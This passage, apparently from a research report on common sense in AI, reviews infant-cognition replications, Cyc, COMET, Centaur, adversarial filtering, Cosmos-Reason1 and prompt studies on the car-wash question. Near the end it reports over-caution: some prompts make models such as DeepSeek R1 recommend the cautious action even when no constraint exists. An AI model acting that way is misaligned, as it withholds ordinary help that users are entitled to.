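Nativists, whose theory supplied the programme's milestones, hold that infants start life with some knowledge of objects and agents, or with systems specialised for acquiring it. On the learning account, infants build this knowledge from general abilities and their own experience, for example by reaching for things themselves before they understand why others reach. Moore, one of the programme's evaluators, was sympathetic to a rival of the nativist theory and recommended *A Dynamic Systems Approach to the Development of Cognition and Action* to the podcast's listeners. In that book, Esther Thelen and Linda Smith explain infants' abilities through the interplay of body, brain and surroundings, without assuming innate concepts.

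The two accounts suggest different designs. A nativist would build representations of objects into the machine, as in ADEPT. Someone who favours the learning account would put more effort into choosing the machine's experience, and might let it act as well as watch. DARPA took no side, and said only that the abilities appear early and support later learning. Engineers don't have to take a side either, because a design that suits a machine may differ from the one evolution produced.

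Whether the findings are true matters more to the engineer, because a test built on a false finding rewards the wrong behaviour. The best-known doubt concerns infants' preference for helpers over hinderers. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When infants of 6 and 10 months were then offered both characters, they mostly reached for the helper.

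Critics argued that the infants simply liked whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, responded with experiments that tested bouncing against social cues, and concluded that infants' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. But other laboratories had trouble reproducing the basic result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate a related study in which 75% of 9-month-olds had preferred a puppet that helped open a box, and failed both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on how to run the hill experiment, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

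The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant studies across many laboratories. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues reported its fourth project in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Following a plan registered in advance, they tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. In the social version, 49.34% of infants preferred the helper. In a comparison version, the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of infants preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

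If about half of the infants saw the social version, the margin of error on the first figure is roughly six percentage points. The result therefore rules out a preference near 75% with this procedure and age group, but not a slight one. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or doesn't exist.

Hamlin co-authored the study, which makes it harder to attribute the result to hostile or careless replication. But McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review by members of the consortium, caution that the failure could be due to the hill procedure, or even to effects of the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than to the infants' preferences. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a positive result from a different procedure, which used a scene involving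 a ball and measured where infants looked instead of where they reached. Its explanation is that looking may be more sensitive than reaching, and that the effect may be larger in the ball scene. Both are plausible, but they also mean that the finding depends on the method.

The programme's list of concepts included a preference for agents that help others. A team that trained a machine to pass a test of this preference might have been copying something that infants don't reliably do. For a product, adults' views of helping and hindering are a better standard anyway, and a developer can ask adults for them.

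One failed replication doesn't discredit the findings about objects, which rest on different experiments, but infant research in general has a measurement problem. Of the first four ManyBabies projects, the first, with 67 laboratories, confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with babies, but several of the later ones found no effect or the opposite of what researchers had predicted. McMillan and colleagues add that an infant may look longer at an event because it is surprised, interested or confused, or because it likes what it sees. Larger samples can't show which explanation is right. A developer who treats looking time as the correct answer for a machine's surprise score therefore can't be sure that the infants were surprised.

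### Training vision models on human similarity judgements

Researchers have collected millions of adults' answers to questions. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used such answers to change how image-recognition networks organise their representations of images.

Their data come from a simple game. A person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. Given a cat, a dog and a van, nearly everyone picks the van. A network might pair the cat with the van because both are white. To compare the two, researchers measure how similar the network's internal codes for each pair of pictures are, and convert the similarities into a probability:

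P(C is the odd one out) = exp(s_AB) / (exp(s_AB) + exp(s_AC) + exp(s_BC))

Here s_AB is the similarity between pictures A and B. If the cat and the dog have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have 0, the network picks the van with probability e² / (e² + 2) ≈ 0.79.

The human answers cover too few pictures to retrain a large network without damaging what it already knows. Muttenthaler and colleagues got around this in three steps:

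1. They took a strong vision network, left it unchanged, and trained a small additional layer that adjusts its codes to fit people's choices. This became the teacher.
2. The teacher played the game on millions of new combinations of pictures, recording how sure it was of each answer.
3. They fine-tuned several other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

The retrained networks matched people's judgements much more often, including new ones that the researchers collected to cover both broad distinctions, such as between animals and vehicles, and fine ones within a category. Their outputs also tended to be uncertain where people were unsure.

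The networks retrained to be more human-like generally did better at learning a new category from very few examples, recognising kinds of object that differed from those they had trained on, and classifying natural photographs that often fool image classifiers. The size of the gain varied between networks and tasks. Some of it could come from what the teacher network had learned before it was adjusted to match human judgements, since its answers pass that on too. A developer considering the method should compare it with training on answers from the same teacher without the human adjustment.

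Resembling people does not always help a network either. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks and found that those most like people and those least like people both learned new categories from few examples better than those in between. The networks most like people also coped better with unusual or altered images, which fits the results of Muttenthaler and colleagues, but neither study tested common-sense decisions. A robot that groups pictures as people do is less likely to mistake a white cat for part of a van, but it still has to work out that the cat may run into the road.

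### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by Binz and colleagues and also published in *Nature* in 2025, extends learning from human answers to decisions. It presents Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. The team rewrote 160 experiments as text, including more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done before. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of the human choices, and they adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

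Binz and colleagues scored each model by the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to a person's actual choice. On participants left out of the training, Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and psychologists' models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment, 0.56. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64, compared with 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the specialised models.

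Predicting the choices of new participants in familiar experiments is an easy test of generalisation, so the team also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data. One had a new cover story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Another offered three options instead of two. A third tested logical reasoning, a field missing from the training data. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in all three.

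So training on human behaviour reduced errors outside the training set, but an error here means failing to predict what a person does, even when the person is wrong. A perfect predictor of Rapidata's respondents would give walking to the car wash a probability of 0.285. A developer could use such a predictor to find out which instructions in an app confuse users, but would not want it to advise those users. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on general language-model benchmarks, and it scored about the same as Llama. This suggests that the training did little harm to the model's other abilities, but gives no sign that imitating people made it more sensible.

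The main dispute is whether Centaur models human thinking at all. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers, Puebla and colleagues showed that it could repeat back 256 digits, when people typically manage about seven, and could give reaction times of one millisecond. They argue that a system without human limits can't explain human behaviour, however well it predicts choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues had Centaur take part in experiments without giving it a real person's earlier choices, which make the next choice easier to predict. They found that its behaviour drifted away from people's.

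Liu and Ding's *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) raises the objection that matters most for common sense, which is that Centaur may partly rely on patterns in the format of the experiments and the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to choose option A. A person would choose A every time, but Centaur often still predicted the choices that people had made under the original instructions. A selectivity score detects the same kind of failure.

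The original paper contains a partial reply to these criticisms. When Binz and colleagues ran Centaur by itself on a task about exploring unfamiliar options, it performed and explored much as people do. They also used Centaur to improve a simple, readable model of decision-making. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple model got wrong, then revised the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. This is a good case for using Centaur as a tool in psychology, even if it works nothing like a mind. It doesn't answer Liu and Ding, because a system that overlooks a changed instruction in an experiment may also overlook one from a user.

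## Supplying common sense through data and training at scale

The engineering strategy includes working out what everyday knowledge a machine lacks and supplying it, which is more direct than modelling infants or adults. Over forty years, engineers have tried writing the knowledge in logic, paying crowds to write it in English, training models on much of the web's text, and training them on the kinds of question they get wrong.

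### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat set out to write common sense down by hand. His project, Cyc, would encode in logic everything a reader must already know to understand 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia. Writers usually leave this knowledge out, a tendency called reporting bias.

A typical Cyc rule states that every animal with a backbone has a mother, who is a female animal:

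∀x (Chordate(x) → ∃y (FemaleAnimal(y) ∧ mother(x, y)))

A separate program, the inference engine, chains such rules together to answer questions. The rules are grouped into microtheories. Each microtheory has to be free of contradictions, but different microtheories may disagree, so wolves can talk in one about fairy tales and not in one about zoology. If the right rules about cars and car washes are present, the engine can deduce that the car has to be taken to the car wash, and an engineer can check every step of the deduction.

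Lenat planned for the project to take ten years, but it ran much longer. By 2002 it had used about $60 million and 600 person-years, and by 2017 it held some 24.5 million rules and facts. The results are hard to judge because, as Davis and Marcus found in their 2015 survey, the project had never published a systematic evaluation. It also seemed to have quietly dropped the encyclopedia goal. The free public version had about two million facts, but most were only about what kind of thing something is. Knowing that a car is a vehicle, for example, doesn't help anyone decide whether to take it along. Outside researchers who tried a larger version found over 20,000 microtheories, some nested up to 50 levels deep and some almost empty.

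Yejin Choi, who led a later common-sense project at the Allen Institute for AI, told Communications of the ACM that Cyc's approach was expensive, slow and "very brittle". Deduction is brittle because a proof fails if even one rule it needs is missing. Davis and Marcus point out that a small stock of everyday facts is of little use when most situations are rare, so the benefit comes only once a large part of the work is complete. Few companies will fund a product that needs so much work before it is useful.

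### ATOMIC and COMET

Programs that collect facts from the web are cheaper than experts, but the results can be odd. In June 2015, Davis and Marcus found that NELL, which had been processing web pages since 2010, had collected 9,047 amphibians but no poems. When they queried another program for things made of wood, its top answers included "furniture" but also "this one" and "the pieces". Extraction scales well, though it can find only what somebody wrote down. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes ASER, a collection of 194 million everyday events that a program extracted from text.

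Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, used crowd workers instead, and let them write in ordinary English. The result was 877,000 short descriptions of what usually leads to an everyday event and what follows from it. Nine types of if-then relation separate causes from effects, actions from mental states, and the person who acts from everyone else. Each entry is a triple made up of an event, a relation and a phrase that completes it, for example:

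(X goes to the mall; because X wanted; to buy clothes)

One relation covers what X needs to do before an event, and a hidden constraint would be listed under it. For "X goes to the store", one such entry is that X needs to drive there.

A fixed table can't contain every event, so Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, trained a network to extend it. They started from GPT, an early OpenAI language model, and fine-tuned it to produce the final phrase of a triple from the first two parts. Training minimised

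loss = −Σ log P(next word of the phrase | event, relation, phrase so far)

COMET completes sentences of a fixed form instead of making deductions, so it always produces some answer, even for an event that nobody entered. For Choi's example, "Alex drives his sister to the mall", COMET produced the completions that Alex might want to be helpful, that he has to start the car first, and that his sister might thank him.

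Human raters accepted 77.5% of COMET's top completions, compared with 86.2% of human-written entries. Quality varied by relation. For what a person needs to do beforehand, raters accepted 85.6% of COMET's phrases, slightly more than the 82.0% they accepted from people. For what happens to the person afterwards, they accepted 53.0% of COMET's phrases and 83.9% of those from people.

The strong result on preconditions, which looks promising for the car-wash question, applies only to the single most likely phrase. When Bosselut and colleagues took ten phrases per event, raters accepted only 64% of the preconditions. An assistant that checked all ten would consider many things that don't matter, and one that checked only the top phrase could miss something that does. The raters were also lenient, accepting "gets fat" as an effect of "X eats red meat", which is at best sometimes true. COMET produces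 what tends to go with an event, but something else still has to determine which of those things matter to the question.

### What a model learns from text

COMET also gives a rough measure of how much everyday knowledge a model gains from pretraining on text. When Bosselut and colleagues trained the same network without GPT's pretraining, the share of acceptable phrases fell from 56% to 50%, averaged over all nine relations with ten phrases each. Pretraining also reduced the need for hand-written examples. A pretrained network trained on a tenth of ATOMIC assigned higher probability to unseen entries than an unpretrained one trained on all of it, although its phrases overlapped slightly less with the human-written ones.

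Text contains common-sense knowledge even though people leave the obvious unsaid, because obvious facts affect which words come next. Hardly anyone writes that a car has to be at the car wash, but people do write that they pulled into one, or sat inside while the brushes went round. A network predicts such sentences better if it has learned where the car is. Each sentence gives very little evidence of this, but the evidence adds up over billions of sentences.

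A network trained this way may learn only a stand-in for the fact, and the stand-in can fail. Davis and Marcus give an example from 2015, when Google Translate correctly used the German word for "functioning" in "The telephone is working", because that word often occurs near "telephone". For "The telephone on the desk is working", it used the word for "labouring". The association it had learned helped only when "telephone" and "working" were close together. Today's language models use far more context, but Li and colleagues' distance curves seem to show a related error, in which the usual association between "near" and "walk" persists where it shouldn't.

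A model may fail to use a fact even if it has learned it properly. Davis and Marcus, in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the end of 2024, describe an office task in which an AI agent had to write its responses to a file called "answer.docx". The agent filled the file with plain text, although the ".docx" extension marks a Word document. The underlying language model could almost certainly have explained the extension if asked. Training on more text about file formats would probably not have helped, because nothing in the instruction prompted the model to use what it had already read. Pretraining rewards a model for recalling a fact when the surrounding words call for it, which they don't do when a constraint is hidden.

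### Adversarial filtering

If general reading leaves gaps, a developer can look for the gaps and aim at them. Adversarial filtering does this by keeping only the test items that current models fail. Rowan Zellers and colleagues used it in 2018 to build SWAG, the question set on which BERT soon scored 86%. Each question gives the start of an everyday scene and four possible endings. The method works like this:

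1. Take the real ending of each scene and have a language model write many false ones.
2. Train a second model on part of the data to tell real endings from false ones.
3. In the rest of the data, replace the false endings it spots easily with ones that fool it.
4. Repeat with new splits of the data until the second model does little better than guessing, then have people check that the real ending is still the best one.

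Filtering removes accidental clues, such as when false endings tend to be shorter, but only those that the filtering model can detect. Zellers and colleagues later found that BERT detected others, since it could pick the right ending about three-quarters of the time without seeing the start of the scene, compared with a quarter by guessing. They therefore built a new set, HellaSwag, with BERT as the filter. In 2019 people scored over 95% on it and BERT less than 50%. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 also scored about 95%.

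Part of each recovery is real progress, and part comes from the filtering. In a hypothetical example, two equally good models each fail 200 of 1,000 questions, and 120 of those failures are the same. On a test made of the 200 questions that model A fails, A scores 0%. Model B gets 80 of them right and scores 40%, although it has no more common sense than A. Any new model has the same advantage over the one used for filtering. SaliTrap was filtered to keep requests that a strong model had failed, so it is likely to exaggerate later progress in this way. A filtered set is still a good list of what to work on next, but a rising score on it does not mean an equal improvement in the product.

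### Cosmos-Reason1

NVIDIA has trained a model directly on physical common sense. NVIDIA's *How Do You Teach an AI Model to Reason?* explains that the company writes tests to teach models rules such as "mirrors reflect", "ice melts" and "birds can't fly backwards". Hummingbirds can fly backwards, so the last rule has an exception, as rules of thumb do whether an engineer writes them into a logic program or a training set.

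*Cosmos-Reason1* (2025) describes a language model that also accepts video and is intended for robots and vehicles. The model's designers first listed what it should understand about space, time and fundamental physics. They divided these three categories into 16 subcategories, including what an object can be used for, the order of events, and whether hidden objects still exist. They then fine-tuned the model on videos with questions and worked-out reasoning.

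Reinforcement learning came next, using multiple-choice questions, because a program can mark those automatically. The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt earns a reward for choosing the right option. The training program then compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right attempts then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions should be neither too easy nor too hard for it. The reward depends on the chosen option and not on the quality of the argument, so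 an answer like Sonar's, which recommended driving because walking burns calories, would get full marks.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the version with seven billion adjustable values.

| | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 47.4 | 54.3 | 56.2 |
| Intuitive physics | 42.1 | 74.5 | 81.5 |

The intuitive physics test has three kinds of puzzle, one of which is telling whether a video is running backwards. The score nearly doubled, but NVIDIA made the test questions by the same procedure as the training questions. On the broader test of physical common sense, the score rose by about nine points, mostly from fine-tuning. On RoboFail, which is based on robots' failed attempts at tasks, scores barely changed.

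Targeted training thus worked very well on the tasks it targeted and much less well on others. That may be enough for a warehouse robot if its developers can list most of the situations it will meet, but it is less encouraging for a chat assistant, whose users can ask about anything. NVIDIA (2026) has since announced a successor, Cosmos Reason 2, which it says leads a public ranking called Physical AI Bench. A high rank doesn't show whether the training now carries over better to situations unlike the training data.

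### Reasoning models and everyday logic

Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, so developers of reasoning models have relied heavily on mathematics and code. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) examines how such training affects ordinary reasoning. It compares four open-weight reasoning models with three open-weight models that lack this training, testing whether each can tell if the conclusion follows in 200 short inferences.

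The inferences fall into four groups, depending on whether they hold in everyday reasoning and in textbook logic. The last two columns show how often the models gave the everyday answer, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The non-reasoning models were told to think step by step.

| Everyday reasoning | Textbook logic | Example | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
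| Accepts | Accepts | If it rains, the ground is wet. It is raining, so the ground is wet. | 100% | 99–100% |
| Rejects | Accepts | You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie. | 2.5–22.5% | 25–67% |
| Accepts | Rejects | You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake. | 12–40% | 48–93% |
| Rejects | Rejects | It is raining, so it is raining and cold. | 100% | 81–100% |

In textbook logic, the sentence about lying holds because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. If every permitted course of action includes telling the truth, then every one includes telling the truth or lying. The inference about cake fails because "you may have cake or fruit" guarantees only that at least one of the two is allowed, whereas a host who says it means that the guest may choose either. A hotel's chat assistant that read "guests may use the pool or the sauna" and then wouldn't confirm that a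 guest may use the pool would be following the logic correctly, but it wouldn't be useful to guests.

Both kinds of model wrote out their reasoning, so thinking in steps can't by itself explain the difference. Training is the more likely cause. The best evidence comes from two OLMo models trained from the same base. In the second row of the table, the reasoning version gave the everyday answer 22.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the other version. In the third row, the figures were 34.6% and 47.9%.

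When Ozeki and colleagues told the models to consider what people would naturally infer, the share of everyday answers on the conflicting items rose from 28% to 76% for a Qwen reasoning model and from 9% to 49% for GPT-OSS-120B. The models could evidently follow everyday reasoning more often than they did by default. This is much like the ".docx" failure, though here a single sentence in the prompt corrected a good part of the problem.

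It is debatable how many of these answers are mistakes. The everyday labels come from the literature in logic, philosophy and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues did not check them against people's judgements on a large scale. Someone asked "Does B follow from A?" may reasonably take it as a question about logic. The test also deliberately leaves out knowledge of the world, so its results are weak evidence about questions that need it, such as those about cars and car washes. On questions that do need such knowledge, longer reasoning helped some models in Opper's test and added about three points on BrainBench. A reasoning model doesn't necessarily have more common sense, and a developer can easily check by running the versions with and without reasoning on the product's own questions.

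### Fixing one example at a time

Developers can train a model on the failures that people report. Davis and Marcus think this will never be enough: "Any one example can be fixed, but examples keep rolling in". They grant that newer models no longer made the specific mistakes they had found in GPT-3 in 2020, but those models made others. One of OpenAI's 2024 models treated Earth as visible to an astronaut on the far side of the Moon, and confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replies that later models went on to solve most of the items on Marcus's successive lists.

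Both can be right. Suppose models fail on 100,000 kinds of everyday problem, and each generation learns to solve half of the kinds that the previous one got wrong. Half of any critic's list is then solved within one generation and three-quarters within two, but after ten generations about a hundred kinds remain, enough for a new list. Now suppose instead that developers only train each model on the published lists. Those lists are still solved and new failures still appear, but models continue to fail on nearly all of the 100,000 kinds. Solved lists and new failures are expected in both cases, so neither settles the dispute. The cases differ in whether models improve on problems that nobody has published.

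The most practical test is to write new items with the same hidden constraints in different settings, and to compare two generations of a model on both sets:

memorised part = gain on published items − gain on new items

Suppose the older model gets 20% right on both the published items and the new ones, which suggests that the two sets are equally hard. If the newer model gets 90% of the published items and 80% of the new ones, it has gained 70 points on the first set and 60 on the second, so only 10 of the 70 points look like memorised fixes. If it gets only 30% of the new items, 60 of the 70 points look like memorised fixes. The tester has to write the new items after the newer model's training has ended and keep them private, or they will soon become published items themselves.

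Each new item also needs a matching item without the constraint, such as the gift-card errand, to detect a model that has only memorised "drive" as the answer to any question about a car wash.

Release dates can help rule out fixes aimed at the viral car-wash question. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about a year before the question went viral, so such a fix can't explain why the model answered correctly ten times out of ten in Opper's test. But the model may simply favour driving, as GPT-OSS-120B seems to, and Opper didn't check for this by asking about gift cards.

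A few models, including OLMo, have published training data. Researchers can search it for a famous example and, if they can afford to, retrain the model without it. This would measure the effect of a fix more directly than any comparison of scores.

A product team also needs to know how often failures happen. Lists of failures can't answer that, because critics report the prompts a model got wrong and leave out the ones it got right. Measuring the rate would require drawing situations at random from real use and counting the failures. If the rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 200 tries to find a failure instead of 20, but a patient tester can still fill a list. Davis and Marcus described in 2015 why progress tends to slow as the rate falls. A few common kinds of case make up much of what a system encounters, so early progress is quick, but each later fix covers a rarer situation.

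CORE-100 comes closest to the test with new items, although it has no scores for earlier generations. Li and colleagues ran it five months after the car-wash question went viral. Claude Opus 4.6 got every presence-constraint case right, in scenarios much less famous than the car wash. That is hard to explain by memorised fixes, though the model's tendency to over-activate may have helped. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the same cases, so any fixes its developers had made by then did not work for most situations of this kind.

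## Catching errors before an answer or action takes effect

Retraining a model is slow, and developers who rent one from another company may not be able to retrain it at all. They can instead leave the model unchanged and try to catch mistakes in each answer. They do this by adding instructions to the prompt, running a checker on each proposed answer, or having the system ask the user a question.

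### A four-step prompt

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, builds InterviewMate, which coaches people during job interviews. InterviewMate had once answered the car-wash question correctly when ordinary chat assistants had not, and Jo wanted to know which part of its prompt was responsible. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

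The most effective instruction was to follow STAR, a formula that job candidates use to structure their answers. The model had to state the situation, the task, the action that achieves the task, and the result.

| Instructions | Chose to drive |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
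| All of these, plus retrieved background | 20 of 20 |

Telling the model that the user's car was parked in the driveway helped much less than making it state the task. Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so a task statement about the car makes "drive" a more likely conclusion. The task statement was mainly about the car in all 17 correct STAR answers and about the person in the three wrong ones.

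*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo's follow-up, tested the same ten-line STAR prompt on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model's answer was to drive in all 100 tries. Jo then tested STAR inside InterviewMate's prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. With this longer prompt, the model's answer was to drive in 0 of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

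Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which led the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate manual trial, one reply began "Short answer: Walk", then went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Someone who acted on the first line would have left the car at home.

That reply shows that the problem can happen, but it doesn't explain most of the failures. In the condition that scored 0 of 20, no reply mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model wasn't just reasoning correctly too late. InterviewMate's prompt also included instructions to answer in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps, and to speak as a job candidate. Jo didn't remove these instructions one at a time, so any of them could be responsible.

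Both studies are small, so a score of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 64% to 95%. They cover one question and one company's models, and their only author builds the product, although the follow-up corrects earlier claims in a way that doesn't favor the product. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so STAR may have contributed little to the model's perfect score. Even so, developers should test an instruction inside the full prompt that the product uses, and test it again whenever that prompt changes.

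### How a prompt can seem to work

A prompt that made a model say "drive" to everything would have scored 100% in both of Jo's studies. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring what prompts did to selectivity:

change in selectivity = change in pA − change in pR

As before, pA and pR are how often the model chooses the cautious action with and without the hidden constraint. In a made-up example, adding "watch out for hidden problems" to a prompt raises pA from 0.70 to 0.90 and pR from 0.20 to 0.40. A test made only of questions with hidden constraints would show a gain of 20 percentage points. But selectivity stays at 0.50, because the model also became more cautious when there was no hidden constraint. For example, it would more often tell people to drive to the car wash when they only want to buy a gift card.

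Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, using the matched pairs of CORE-100. One prompt told the model to think step by step, one to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and one to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the twelve preregistered comparisons showed a reliable gain, with DeepSeek R1's selectivity rising by 0.041 when it was told to break down the goal. Six of the twelve estimates were negative.

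Instructing GPT-5.4 to list conditions, a plausible remedy for the car-wash failure, seemed to help on HOB, the looser set of 500 prompts, but not on CORE-100. On HOB, the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, its selectivity changed by −0.044, a drop that was not statistically reliable once Li and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons. Its pA rose by only 0.004, although there was room for a larger gain because GPT-5.4 had been missing about half of the presence constraints, the kind in which an object has to be at the destination.

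Over-caution doesn't explain GPT-5.4's gain on HOB, since the model improved there both with and without the constraint. The two tests differ in wording, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues can't say which difference matters. A total can also mislead by hiding a decline, as Llama 4 Scout's did on HOB. Its overall score rose from 51.2% to 57.8% because it did better on prompts without a constraint, but on prompts with one, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

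The clearest case of over-caution came from a fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's pA hardly changed, but its pR rose by 0.31, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A developer testing only for missed constraints would not have noticed the problem.

Wu and colleagues report better results from prompts. They tested them on SaliTrap, which contains only impossible requests and so can't be used to detect over-caution. Both models they tried had substantially higher pass rates when told to check first whether the task was feasible. Requiring an explicit verdict on feasibility helped less. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then didn't act on it.

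Prompts could still help. Li and colleagues tried one wording of each instruction, and their models already handled most constraints correctly, whereas Sonnet 4.5 failed Jo's question every time without instructions. A prompt may well fix a particular failure that a developer has already found, but there is much less evidence that any prompt improves a model's judgement about constraints in general.

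### Writing the precondition down

A checker outside the model doesn't depend on whether the model follows an instruction. The simplest kind comes from automated planning, a branch of AI in which each action has a list of facts it needs and a list of facts it changes. The car-wash question takes four rules:

| Action | Needs | Makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the car wash | at(you, home) | at(you, wash) |
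| Drive to the car wash | at(you, home), at(car, home) | at(you, wash), at(car, wash) |
| Wash the car | at(you, wash), at(car, wash) | clean(car) |
| Buy a gift card | at(you, wash) | have(card) |

At the start, you and the car are both at home, and the goal is clean(car). If a chat assistant proposes walking, the checker goes through the plan like this:

1. Walking needs at(you, home), which is true. Afterwards you are at the car wash. The rule for walking doesn't mention the car, so the checker leaves the car at home.
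2. Washing the car needs at(car, wash), which is false. The checker rejects the plan and reports the missing fact.

Driving passes both steps. If the goal is have(card), walking passes too, so this checker isn't over-cautious. But it also accepts driving to buy the card, so something else has to select a short walk as the better choice.

The checker catches the error only because someone wrote at(car, wash) in the third row. Without that entry, it would approve walking. The entry can also be wrong. Some companies wash cars at the customer's home, and the checker would reject a good plan to stay there. Something, usually another language model, also has to translate the user's request and the assistant's reply into these terms. If that model records the goal as at(you, wash), the checker will approve walking.

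### Proposing and testing

Having the language model check its own answers would be easier, but *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that language models doing this accept bad solutions and reject good ones. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles about colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour. GPT-4 did worse when it criticized its own solutions, because it failed to recognize correct ones and replaced them with wrong ones.

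LLM-Modulo, the design that Kambhampati and colleagues propose, leaves the testing to separate programs:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. It rewrites the plan in the form that each checker needs.
3. The checkers test the plan. Some test whether it is correct, for example whether every precondition holds and the cost stays within the budget. Others judge style or preference, and these may be language models.
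4. If all the checkers of correctness accept the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the language model tries again.

An objection may be a plain "no" or may name what is wrong. Jo's first study provides a little evidence that naming the problem works. After each of 40 wrong answers given without STAR or facts about the user, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself 39 times. Jo acknowledges that this question is leading, but a checker's report that at(car, wash) is false would be just as leading. The model corrected only two of its three wrong answers with STAR, possibly because it had already built a detailed argument for walking, though three cases are too few to tell.

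The loop can improve results a great deal. On puzzles about stacking blocks, the best model that Kambhampati and colleagues list solved 59% by itself and GPT-4 about a third. With a checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate reached 82%. In logistics problems it reached 70%. But when the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, even the loop reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, then the chance of finding a good plan in k attempts would be

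1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.2 and ten attempts, the probability is about 0.89. For p = 0, it is zero regardless of the number of attempts. A checker can block a bad plan, but it can't produce a good one unless its designers build in that ability.

Passing the checks shows only that a plan satisfies the checkers' rules. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft these rules for each domain and that human experts could then correct them. This division of labour is sensible because models can often state a fact that they fail to use. A model that recommends walking to the car wash may still list "the car is there" when asked what washing a car requires. An expert can review that list once, before any customer relies on it.

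Reviewing rules in advance suits a product with a limited set of tasks, such as a booking system or a warehouse robot, but not a general chat assistant. Even travel planning, which has fairly clear rules, proved difficult. With the best prompting method, GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced acceptable plans only 0.7% of the time. The loop raised success to about six times the baseline, but most plans would still fail. The claim that language models can't plan at all is based on models from 2024 and earlier, so it needs testing on current ones. The case for a checker is less dated because it applies to any model that sometimes makes mistakes.

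### What a robot can do and what it should do

A robot needs to check its actions before it moves. One early method was SayCan, which Google researchers presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the can". SayCan scores every skill and carries out the one with the highest score:

score = usefulness × feasibility

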